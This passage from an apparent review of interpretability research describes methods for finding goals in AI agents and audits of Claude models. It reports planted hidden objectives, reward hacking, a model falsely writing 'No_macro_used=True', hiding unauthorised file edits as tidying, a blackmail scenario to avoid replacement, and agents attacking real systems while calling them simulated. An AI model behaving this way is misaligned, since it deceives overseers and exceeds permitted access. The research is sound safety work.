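The AI chooses treatment B for ordinary patients under either model, but for patients on the second drug it chooses B under the first model and A under the second. No amount of data on ordinary patients can show which treatment it will choose for the others. Bellot and colleagues calculate that the AI's estimate of treatment B's advantage could be anywhere from −0.4 to +0.8 on a scale from −1 to +1.

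Both models in the table have the same goal of making patients healthy. The advantage's possible range widens if the goal is also uncertain. Suppose the AI has learned to pursue its own measure of health, which is positive in at least 90% of the cases where the doctors' measure is positive. The advantage could then be anything from −0.64 to +0.82. If an observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the behaviour places no limit on the advantage.

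Bellot and colleagues show that an observer who watches an agent in several environments can still narrow the possibilities and sometimes rule out certain actions. Arghal and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an observer who can design the environments could in principle identify the goal, but only if the agent always acts optimally and generalises perfectly, and language-model agents do neither.

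High benchmark scores can be just as ambiguous. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in the household game ALFWorld, a fixed search routine that notes one fact about each container solved every unseen game, in 9.7 steps on average. When each attempt to handle an object had a 30% chance of failing without warning, the routine's success rate fell to 33.6%. An agent can therefore win the standard game without checking whether its actions bring it closer to the requested outcome.

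### Moving the target in a maze

The first agent that researchers redirected by editing its internal record of a target was a small network that moves through mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied this network, which other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right of the maze. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

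Distance partly predicted whether the network went to the cheese or the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the two divided, three measures of distance predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. Straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after accounting for the number of steps, so the network seems to respond to cheese that is close in a straight line, even if walls make the path long.

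The network has 128 channels at its halfway point, each a 16×16 grid of activations that corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that were active at the position of the cheese. They replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze and checked whether the network's preferred move changed at the point where the paths divided. It changed in 40% of mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the choice mainly through the position of the cheese.

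The researchers then set one activation out of 32,768 to a high value at a square they chose. The network often walked to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. It had to find its way around the walls to get there, so the edit changed its target while leaving it able to navigate.

Editing the channels only partly controlled where the network went. Mini and colleagues measured the average probability per step of following the direct path to a target square. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 per step, the network would complete a ten-step path without a detour less than 3% of the time. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

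The edit may also have changed something closer to a belief than a goal. The channels record where the cheese is, so the network may still have had the goal of reaching the cheese but acted as if the cheese had moved. A more direct test would leave the recorded position of the cheese alone and switch the network's preference from the cheese to the corner. The Sokoban edits have a similar limit, because they changed the agent's route but not its goal.

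### A search for goals that mostly failed

*Searching for Goals*, a blog post, describes an attempt to find goals that researchers could replace inside an agent that acts in a more varied environment. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. Players gather resources, craft tools and fight monsters, so the agent might plausibly keep track of its current goal.

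Linear probes on the agent's activations predicted its likely next aims with high accuracy, but probes on the raw observation alone did equally well. What the agent can see and what it is carrying often make the best next step obvious. Adding the directions from the activation probes to the agent's activations did not make it pursue other aims.

The post's evidence is too weak to support its conclusion that the agent does not seem to represent explicit goals. The agent might represent a goal in a form that a linear probe cannot read, and the comparison is not very informative if the answer can nearly always be inferred from the observation. A better test would use situations in which two goals are equally sensible and check whether the activations predict which one the agent will choose.

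Changing the agent's weights worked much better. The researchers trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, while discouraging large changes to the weights. They then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough to make it perform as well as the retrained version.

This is a strong intervention, but the transplant brings in the results of new training, so it does not show that the original agent already contained a replaceable goal. In the post, the researchers favor the explanation that the agent has many learned reactions and that the transplanted weights strengthen the relevant ones, such as those for hunting cows. They found no general goal slot into which they could put any outcome they chose.

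### Goal drift or a failing run?

Much of the interest in language-model agents' goals comes from concern about goal drift. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a form of drift in which a temporary subgoal dominates the overall task. For example, an agent may keep searching for information that it has already found.

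*Goal-Drift Probes* (2026) reports an attempt to predict goal drift from the activations of a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agent in ALFWorld. One linear probe identified the agent's task with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each task) of 83.4%. Another predicted failure three steps in advance, with an AUC of 0.989. Results were similar for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

The number of steps taken so far could explain such a result. In a game with a step limit, an agent that has not finished after many steps will probably fail, and a probe could succeed just by reading the step number. The researchers therefore removed the step number from the activations linearly. The usual way to do this is to fit a straight line to each activation and subtract it:

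h̃_t = h_t − (a + b·t)

Here h_t is the activation at step t, and a and b are vectors fitted by regression. The AUC was still at least 0.939 at every layer, so a steady trend over the run does not explain the result.

But the control removes only linear trends across steps. If a feature switches on after step 25 of 30, subtracting the best straight line still leaves its highest values at the end of the run, so a probe could use it to recognise late steps. Comparing successful and failing runs at the same step would be a more convincing control.

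Even with a perfect control for time, the probe might be detecting a run that is going badly rather than a lost goal. An agent that is about to fail may be repeating itself, visiting empty cupboards or receiving error messages, all of which affect its activations. Two results support this simpler explanation. The directions for different kinds of failure were very similar, with cosine similarities of at least 0.79, and the researchers describe them as a single "about-to-fail" axis. The probe also worked on types of task missing from its training data, with an average AUC of 0.99. A signal that barely depends on the type of failure or the task probably carries little information about which goal the agent has.

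The task probe is more relevant to goals, but the task description stays in the prompt throughout the run, and the objects the agent handles also give clues about the task. To test for drift, researchers could check whether the decoded task changes before the agent's actions do. They could also patch in the task representation from another run and see whether the agent carries out that task. The failure probe could still be useful for warning of failures without these tests, although its AUC was lower, at 0.88 to 0.91, on runs collected separately.

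### A hidden aim that researchers planted

A method for finding goals is easier to check when researchers already know the model's goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a particular goal and conceal it. The goal was to do whatever the model believed reward models score highly, even if users would not want it. Developers train reward models to imitate human ratings, then use them to score a language model's answers during training.

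The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the flaws. The model began to exploit the other five as well, which suggests that it had learned more than 47 separate habits. It also exploited new flaws described in a news article in its prompt.

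These tests use only behaviour to distinguish the model's goal from its means of reaching it. Chocolate is one means of getting a high score, and the model adopted others when it learned of them. Marks and colleagues accordingly define a model as having an objective if it acts consistently with pursuing that objective across many settings, including new ones. Their definition does not require the model to represent the objective internally.

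Four teams who did not know the aim then tried to find it. The table shows how long each took to discover that the model knew about the invented flaws.

| Team | Access | Elapsed hours | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 |
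| 4 | Model's answers only | Not found after 14 | Not found after 70 |

The fastest team entered the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and checked which features became active. One responded to text about flaws in reward models, which led the team to the invented documents. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary semantic search for the same sentence also returned one of the documents, as the 20th result. The search used a small separate model, so finding that document did not require access to Haiku's internals.

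Other results are better evidence that the features reveal something about the model. In 100 ordinary conversations, two features about reward-model flaws were active on the token that opens the assistant's turn, one in 96% of the conversations and the other in 91%. The researchers could also use the features to find the documents starting from examples of the odd behaviour, such as a recipe with chocolate in it, whereas searching by meaning usually failed with such examples.

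The causal evidence from steering is less consistent. Changing the reward-model features had large effects on the odd behaviours, but for some flaws, strengthening the features made the behaviour less likely. Marks and colleagues had no explanation for this. In their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to examine a model with the same kind of hidden aim. They found that mechanisms for pursuing the aim were embedded in the model's representation of the Assistant, the character that answers users. This is consistent with the finding that some features are active whenever the assistant's turn begins. It also suggests that the aim persists across conversations, but it does not show that researchers could replace the aim with a different one.

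### "Reward" and "secretly" in the Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to the model from the audit. They read its activations at the start of its answers to three kinds of prompt: unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", requests that tend to trigger the odd behaviour, and questions about the model itself. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the 25 highest-scoring tokens for all three kinds, but never for a comparison model without the planted aim. The logit lens showed neither word.

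The researchers also studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. In one prompt, they requested a function to check credit card numbers and included no test to cheat on. They made the answer begin with "I" and read the activations at that word. The lens showed "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick" for the cheating model, and words such as "code" and "request" for a normal model.

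The order of training makes it unclear whether these words reflect the model's intention. The model was first trained on documents that described ways of cheating, and then learned to cheat often during reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The deceptive words already appeared clearly after training on the documents alone. Reinforcement learning strengthened them, and later safety training partly weakened them. The lens may therefore show a topic that the documents had associated with the assistant, which became linked to a policy of cheating only later. The documents could also have created an inclination to cheat before the model had any practice at it.

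Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether planted ethical principles affected a model's behaviour. They trained the model to state the principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same situations without an interruption, although the training had not directly rewarded this. In these uninterrupted situations, the lens now showed words such as "honest" and "integrity", and ablating these representations removed most of the improvement. The ablation is intervention evidence, whereas the "reward" and "secretly" results are only readouts. Still, a principle such as honesty guides how a model acts and does not specify an outcome, so it is not quite a goal in the sense used here.

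### Would the same methods find an aim that nobody planted?

Planted goals are useful for comparing methods, and *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides an open version of the audited model for that purpose. But success on such models is a poor guide to how well the methods would work on a goal that arose by accident.

One problem is that training on a narrow subject leaves unusually strong traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 models with planted behaviours, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters, with those of the original models on text unrelated to those behaviours. The differences still revealed the subject of the training, and they masked the traces of ordinary chat training. An aim that emerged from training on many tasks would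 probably leave a much weaker and more scattered signal. The researchers recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training of models with planted behaviours.

The audited model was also easier to investigate because its training documents stated the key facts outright, and three of the teams had those documents. Marks and colleagues point out that these explicit statements may have helped the sparse autoencoders learn relevant features and helped the model put its aim into words. If an aim develops by accident, there may not be any documents that describe it, and the original model may not help either if the aim began to form during pretraining.

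The researchers who used the Jacobian lens also knew which words to count. An investigator who didn't know the agent's goal would see a long list of words for every token and have to decide which were suspicious. A low rate of false alarms matters little when two words are compared across a few dozen prompts, but it could be a serious problem when thousands of words are checked over a long agent run.

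Finding nothing would be equally hard to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised bad behaviour might bypass the J-space, as other practised skills do. Because researchers know which aims they planted, they can tell when a method misses one, but this does not tell them how many unplanted aims it would miss.

### States, tendencies or descriptions?

It has so far been natural to treat a goal as a state that a model either has or lacks, and Chalmers defends a moderate version of this view. He argues that it is hard to explain what an AI system does without something like goals and models of the world, but that these need not be conscious, or even mental. In a minimal sense, a thermostat represents the current temperature and has the goal of reaching another one. A system also does not need a separate component for each goal, and an explanation in terms of goals can be correct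 alongside one in terms of algorithms.

A second view is that an apparent single goal is often a collection of tendencies, each triggered by particular circumstances. The maze network, which went for the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, fits this view well, as does the Craftax agent. On this view, researchers should find out which tendencies exist and what activates them, rather than ask what the agent's real goal is. The view explains the audited model less well, because separate habits would not lead a model to exploit flaws it had only just read about, although a general tendency to please reward models might.

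The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a third view, that we are justified in treating something as having beliefs and goals if doing so predicts its behaviour well. He called this treatment the intentional stance. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. The description is useful whatever is happening in the bear's brain. Researchers who accept this view can attribute a goal to a language model without first finding one inside it. Marks and colleagues' definition of an objective is similar in spirit.

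The medical AI shows the problem with relying on behaviour alone. Two descriptions of an agent can both fit everything it has done so far but predict different behaviour in the future. A follower of Dennett could reasonably reply that the better description is the one that also predicts behaviour in new situations, but a developer has to decide whether to release a model before those situations arise. Evidence about the model's internals could help the developer choose between the descriptions, even if goals are only a useful way to describe behaviour.

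Chalmers also explains why finding a concept is not enough to find a goal. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Finding a complete statement is not enough either, because a model could represent "a war will break out" as a prediction, a supposition or an aim. Philosophers call these relations to a statement propositional attitudes. Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a system that would record a model's most important attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, the judgement that a certain queen move will win (with a probability of 0.8), and then the goal of making that move.

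Current methods are far from producing such a log. Sparse autoencoders and the Jacobian lens mostly identify single concepts, so "reward" in a readout could reflect a goal, a belief about training or a topic. Probes that detect which concepts belong together can recover simple statements, such as where a person lives, but not the model's attitude to them. Written reasoning uses full sentences and may name a goal, but it can omit or misstate what causes the model's choice.

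Goals are harder to decode than beliefs because researchers have no record of a model's true goal to use as a label when training a probe. To train a probe for what a model represents about a board game, by contrast, they can label each example with the true position of the pieces. If they label examples with the goal stated in the prompt, the probe may learn only to read the prompt. If they infer the goal from the model's behaviour, several goals may fit. If they deliberately instil a goal in the model, the probe may learn to recognise traces of how they did so.

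## What have developers learned by looking inside misbehaving agents?

Researchers who plant a goal in a model can check their findings against it. When nobody planned an agent's misbehavior, its developer has only the log, the model's written reasoning and the activations to work from. In the cases below, Anthropic investigated its own models, mostly with a new tool that turns an activation into a paragraph of text. Its findings therefore depend largely on how reliable that text is.

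### Turning an activation into text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a pair of language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only that description and tries to rebuild the activation. The researchers train both to reduce the rebuilding error:

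L = E ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here h is the original activation, V(h) is the description, R(V(h)) is the rebuilt activation, and E is the average over many activations and descriptions. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller errors. Together they form a natural language autoencoder, or NLA.

The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

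FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The finished NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the text loses 20% to 40% of the variation between activations.

A description can produce a low rebuilding error without being readable or true, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To avoid this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of ordinary text, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting far from its starting point. They found little sign of a code, since paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

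For the summaries, the researchers had asked Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point in the text. The verbalizer therefore began by learning to produce plausible guesses about a model's thoughts, and the researchers acknowledge that this adds unknown biases.

### What the Opus 4.6 audit found

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The same early signs appeared in four conversations that switched to other languages.

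The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language, and they later found such examples. Finding them is a good check because the training data exist independently of the NLA, but only retraining without those examples would prove that they caused the behaviour.

In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although it had been instructed to report results accurately. Researchers can't tell from the log alone whether the model overlooked the tool's result or knowingly left it out.

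The NLA suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later returned to that answer. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active on the original problem, and when the model wrote its answer, it attended more strongly to this early result than to the tool's.

The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. Their conclusion is plausible, but the graph doesn't test it. The graph traces only where the number came from, so it can't show why the model left out the conflict.

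The researchers also tested whether a description can identify something that the model uses. They showed Opus 4.6 a formula that rewarded even numbers, then asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the NLA's description of one token in the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty" and steered the model at that token:

h_new = h + α(R(edited text) − R(original text))

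where α sets the strength. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. Because the edit changed only the description of the reward, it probably did not work by directly promoting odd numbers. This is intervention evidence, but the setting was fragile. Small changes to the prompt affected whether the model gave even numbers at all, and the result did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public API.

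Motives are harder to check. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, used a macro in a training task that forbade macros, and its script contained the line `No_macro_used=True`. The false statement is visible in the script. According to the NLA's output, the model was also thinking about a grader and meant to mislead it, but the model's text never mentioned this.

Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* recounts a similar case from Anthropic's system card for the model. The model inserted code that gave it permission to edit a file it should not have been able to access. It then removed the traces and described this as harmless tidying. Internal representations of concealment and strategic manipulation were active, and a verbalizer described the action as "cleanup to avoid detection". Agreement between two tools is stronger evidence than a reading from one, but both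 might simply reflect what kind of action this was. The result would be more convincing if the same signals were absent when the model removed temporary code for an innocent reason.

### Suspicions that the model did not write down

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves differently. To look for suspicions that Opus 4.6 hadn't written down, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of its responses and used the NLA to describe the activations there. They counted a response as "aware" if at least one description indicated a test.

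Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this happened in 16% of runs in a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations. If each of 50 tokens in a response had a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of ordinary conversations would be flagged, so the false-alarm rate per token must be much lower than 1%.

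The researchers have no record of what the model believed, so they tested the measure by changing conditions that should affect the belief. Steering the model towards or away from its representation of being in a test moved the measure in the expected direction in all six evaluations they tried. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations, although some of the differences were within the noise.

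Given these checks, the measure probably tracks how much a situation seems like a test to the model. The percentages are less informative because the rule of one token in 50 is arbitrary. Recognising the format of a famous benchmark is also different from suspecting a safety test.

The method can also miss awareness. In a simulated scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, the NLA measure found less awareness than the model had expressed in its own writing. Most of the randomly chosen tokens fell outside the relevant passage, but even tokens right next to the written suspicion produced descriptions that did not mention it. The absence of suspicion in NLA descriptions is therefore weak evidence that a model suspects nothing.

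### An audit without the training data

The researchers also returned to the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit flaws in reward models. The human teams that found its hidden aim had access to its training data. This time, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 audited the model. The audit counted as a success if the agent established that the model had learned that its odd behaviours exploited documented flaws.

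Without the training data, the agent usually failed, but it did better with an NLA. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

The researchers had made the NLA from the audited model, so the verbalizer started with that model's knowledge of the flaws. It may have drawn partly on this knowledge instead of reading everything from the activation. That would be a problem mainly for auditors who want to know what the model was using at a particular token, not just what it has learned.

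The choice of layer also mattered. An NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned flaws in reward models, while NLAs trained two thirds of the way through mentioned only the individual habits. When the agent could search the pretraining documents, ordinary search worked so well that the NLA added nothing.

### When the description is wrong

NLAs often invent details. When given a text about Korean historical records, one NLA named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Their statements about a text's general theme were correct more often than the names or quotations they gave, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were correct more often than isolated ones.

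Deleting a true statement from a description generally damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show which statements were false. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training even as the reconstruction improved, so a high FVE does not guarantee that a description is accurate.

Researchers measured these errors only for statements about the input text, which they could check against the text itself. Investigators usually want to know about the model's thoughts, which they can't check this way. The verbalizer is a language model and can draw its own inferences, so it might describe a motive that the activation doesn't contain.

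The NLA also writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to apply to every token of a run longer than about 10,000 tokens. Many agent runs are longer, so someone has to choose which parts to examine. Dubach warns in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that if developers reward models for activations with harmless-looking descriptions, the models may learn to game the descriptions, which would make the method much less useful for audits.

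### Did the agents believe their targets were simulated?

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) makes the most serious use of these tools so far. It examines incidents in which Claude models on security exercises gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The models had been told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

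Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model mostly wrote that the outside systems were part of a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this explanation, then investigated whether it was true. In a third incident, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was real but assumed the exercise covered it, so its written reasoning already showed that it did not think the target was simulated.

Much of the evidence was behavioural. Separate copies of Mythos 5 judged 79% of the incident's tool results to be signs of a real system when they saw the results one at a time. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgement in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions.

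The investigators also replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. When they gave it stronger evidence that the target was a real system, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead did not change significantly. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet reliably stopped the model from taking its original route.

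The investigators then read the activations with NLAs and with the template lens, or T-lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. They counted a rationalisation signal in an answer only if it appeared at ten or more tokens in at least three of five repeated NLA readings.

| Text examined | Signal in the activations | How often | Check |
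|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5's sentences calling the environment simulated | Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" (T-lens) | 11.6% of token positions | 8.2% in matched text |
| Mythos 5's reasoning for actions it called simulated | "This is real" (NLA) | 44 of 234 actions | No such wording in the nearby text |
| Mythos 5's answers that its actions were harmless | Rationalisation (NLA) | 103 of 2,430 answers | Repeated readings |
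| Research model's answers that it would not attack a real target, after which it continued | Rationalisation (NLA) | 10 of 210 answers | No reliable signal in answers where it stopped |

Anthropic regards these results as only weak evidence that the models' statements did not fully match their internal states, which seems right. An NLA might output "building a justification for continuing" just because the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated. The word "real" is also ambiguous, since it can describe a web page that loaded properly, even if the page is part of the exercise.

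The control for the research model may also be weak. The model gave 225 answers that it would not attack a real target, and it continued after 210 of them. If the control consisted of the other 15, a signal with the same underlying rate of about 5% would be absent from all 15 nearly half the time.

All four results are readouts, so they cannot show whether an unwritten doubt affected what either model did. To test this, investigators could change "real" to "simulated" in the description, much like the edit from "reward" to "penalty", then steer with the difference and see whether the next action changes. For now, the case that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased depends mainly on the replays and the separate judgements. The activations add a hint that it had doubts it did not write down.

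The incident also shows why developers want evidence beyond the written reasoning. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it had access to the reasoning, because it classified the actions as permitted based on the references to a simulation. With the reasoning hidden, it flagged about 50%, though it did so using only the record of actions, without the activations.

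A separate incident happened in July 2026 during security tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study for AISI, examined the causes of that behaviour using simulated replications, written reasoning and direct questions. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it targeted were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. Direct questions and simulated replications can therefore expose a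 mismatch between a model's statements and its actions, and outside investigators can use them without access to the model's weights.

### How much detail does an investigator need?

The tools used in these investigations give a coarser picture than a full circuit would, but at least one leading laboratory now favours such tools. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains the team's move away from reverse-engineering whole models. The team now works on proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for safety problems. It recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail.

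Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* presents the pivot as a way to test ideas against critical safety problems in today's models. Podcast host Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead" and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what models are thinking.

One objection is that nobody can tell in advance which basic research will be useful. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how understanding mechanics or evolution would change the world. The DeepMind team's approach allows some curiosity-driven research, but sets a time limit and uses a proxy task at the end to check the result. This only partly answers the objection, because a discovery as important as Newton's might not help with any task that researchers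 can measure at the time.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticizes judging interpretability methods against methods that ignore a model's internals and take fewer resources. It argues that this comparison leads researchers to keep work that scores well rather than work that increases understanding. The post argues that NLAs fail by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description and the verbalizer can report thoughts the model didn't have.

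The tool does have these weaknesses, but it is more useful to investigators than this criticism suggests. In the Russian and arithmetic cases, the NLA supplied a hypothesis that researchers then supported with training data or an attribution graph. The criticism is stronger for the macro and cybersecurity incidents, where the descriptions concerned motives or beliefs that researchers could not check this way.

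Other researchers still think a detailed understanding is achievable. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI startup Goodfire, argued that most neurons are legible. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks about acquiring or partnering with Goodfire. Transluce has also published circuits at the level of individual neurons.

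Cammarata's claim that most neurons are interpretable conflicts with the usual view that superposition makes single neurons poor units for circuit analysis. If the claim is right, researchers could build circuits from the model's own neurons instead of a transcoder's features, and would avoid the transcoder's errors.

But even when each part of an explanation is easy to understand, the whole can be too long to follow, like Gong and colleagues' tool-call circuit, or incomplete, like any one of Yavuz's alternative groups of neurons. Interpretable neurons would remove one obstacle to explaining an agent's run, but the run would still be long and its inputs would still change.

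How much detail investigators need depends on the question. A rough description was enough to find the faulty training examples behind the Russian replies. To learn whether Mythos 5 acted despite believing its targets were real, investigators would need to know how that information influenced its choice, and none of the readings showed this.

### Three ways to explain the answer 491

The case of the rigged code tool shows what an investigator can conclude about one action from a textual reading, a probe and a traced circuit.

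The NLA's description suggests that the model had already computed 491 and detected that the tool returned a different answer. The NLA is especially useful because the investigator doesn't need to suspect this beforehand. A theme that recurs at several tokens is worth testing, but the description alone doesn't show that the model knew about the conflict, let alone that it meant to hide it.

To use a probe, the investigator has to choose a question in advance. They could collect many runs in which a tool's result either agrees or conflicts with the model's own answer, and train the probe to tell them apart. If it worked on new runs, including ones with different kinds of problem, they could conclude, with a known error rate, that information about the conflict was probably present when the model wrote 491. A linear probe also takes little enough compute to run on every token, and is much less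 able than a verbalizer to invent things. But it wouldn't show whether the model used this information or where 491 came from.

The attribution graph links the answer to a calculation the model made before it called the tool. The investigator could test this link by suppressing the features for the early result. If the model then reported the tool's result, 492, the early result had probably outweighed it. That would explain the number in this run, but not why the model failed to mention the conflict. The investigator would have to trace that separately, starting from the point where the model could have mentioned it.
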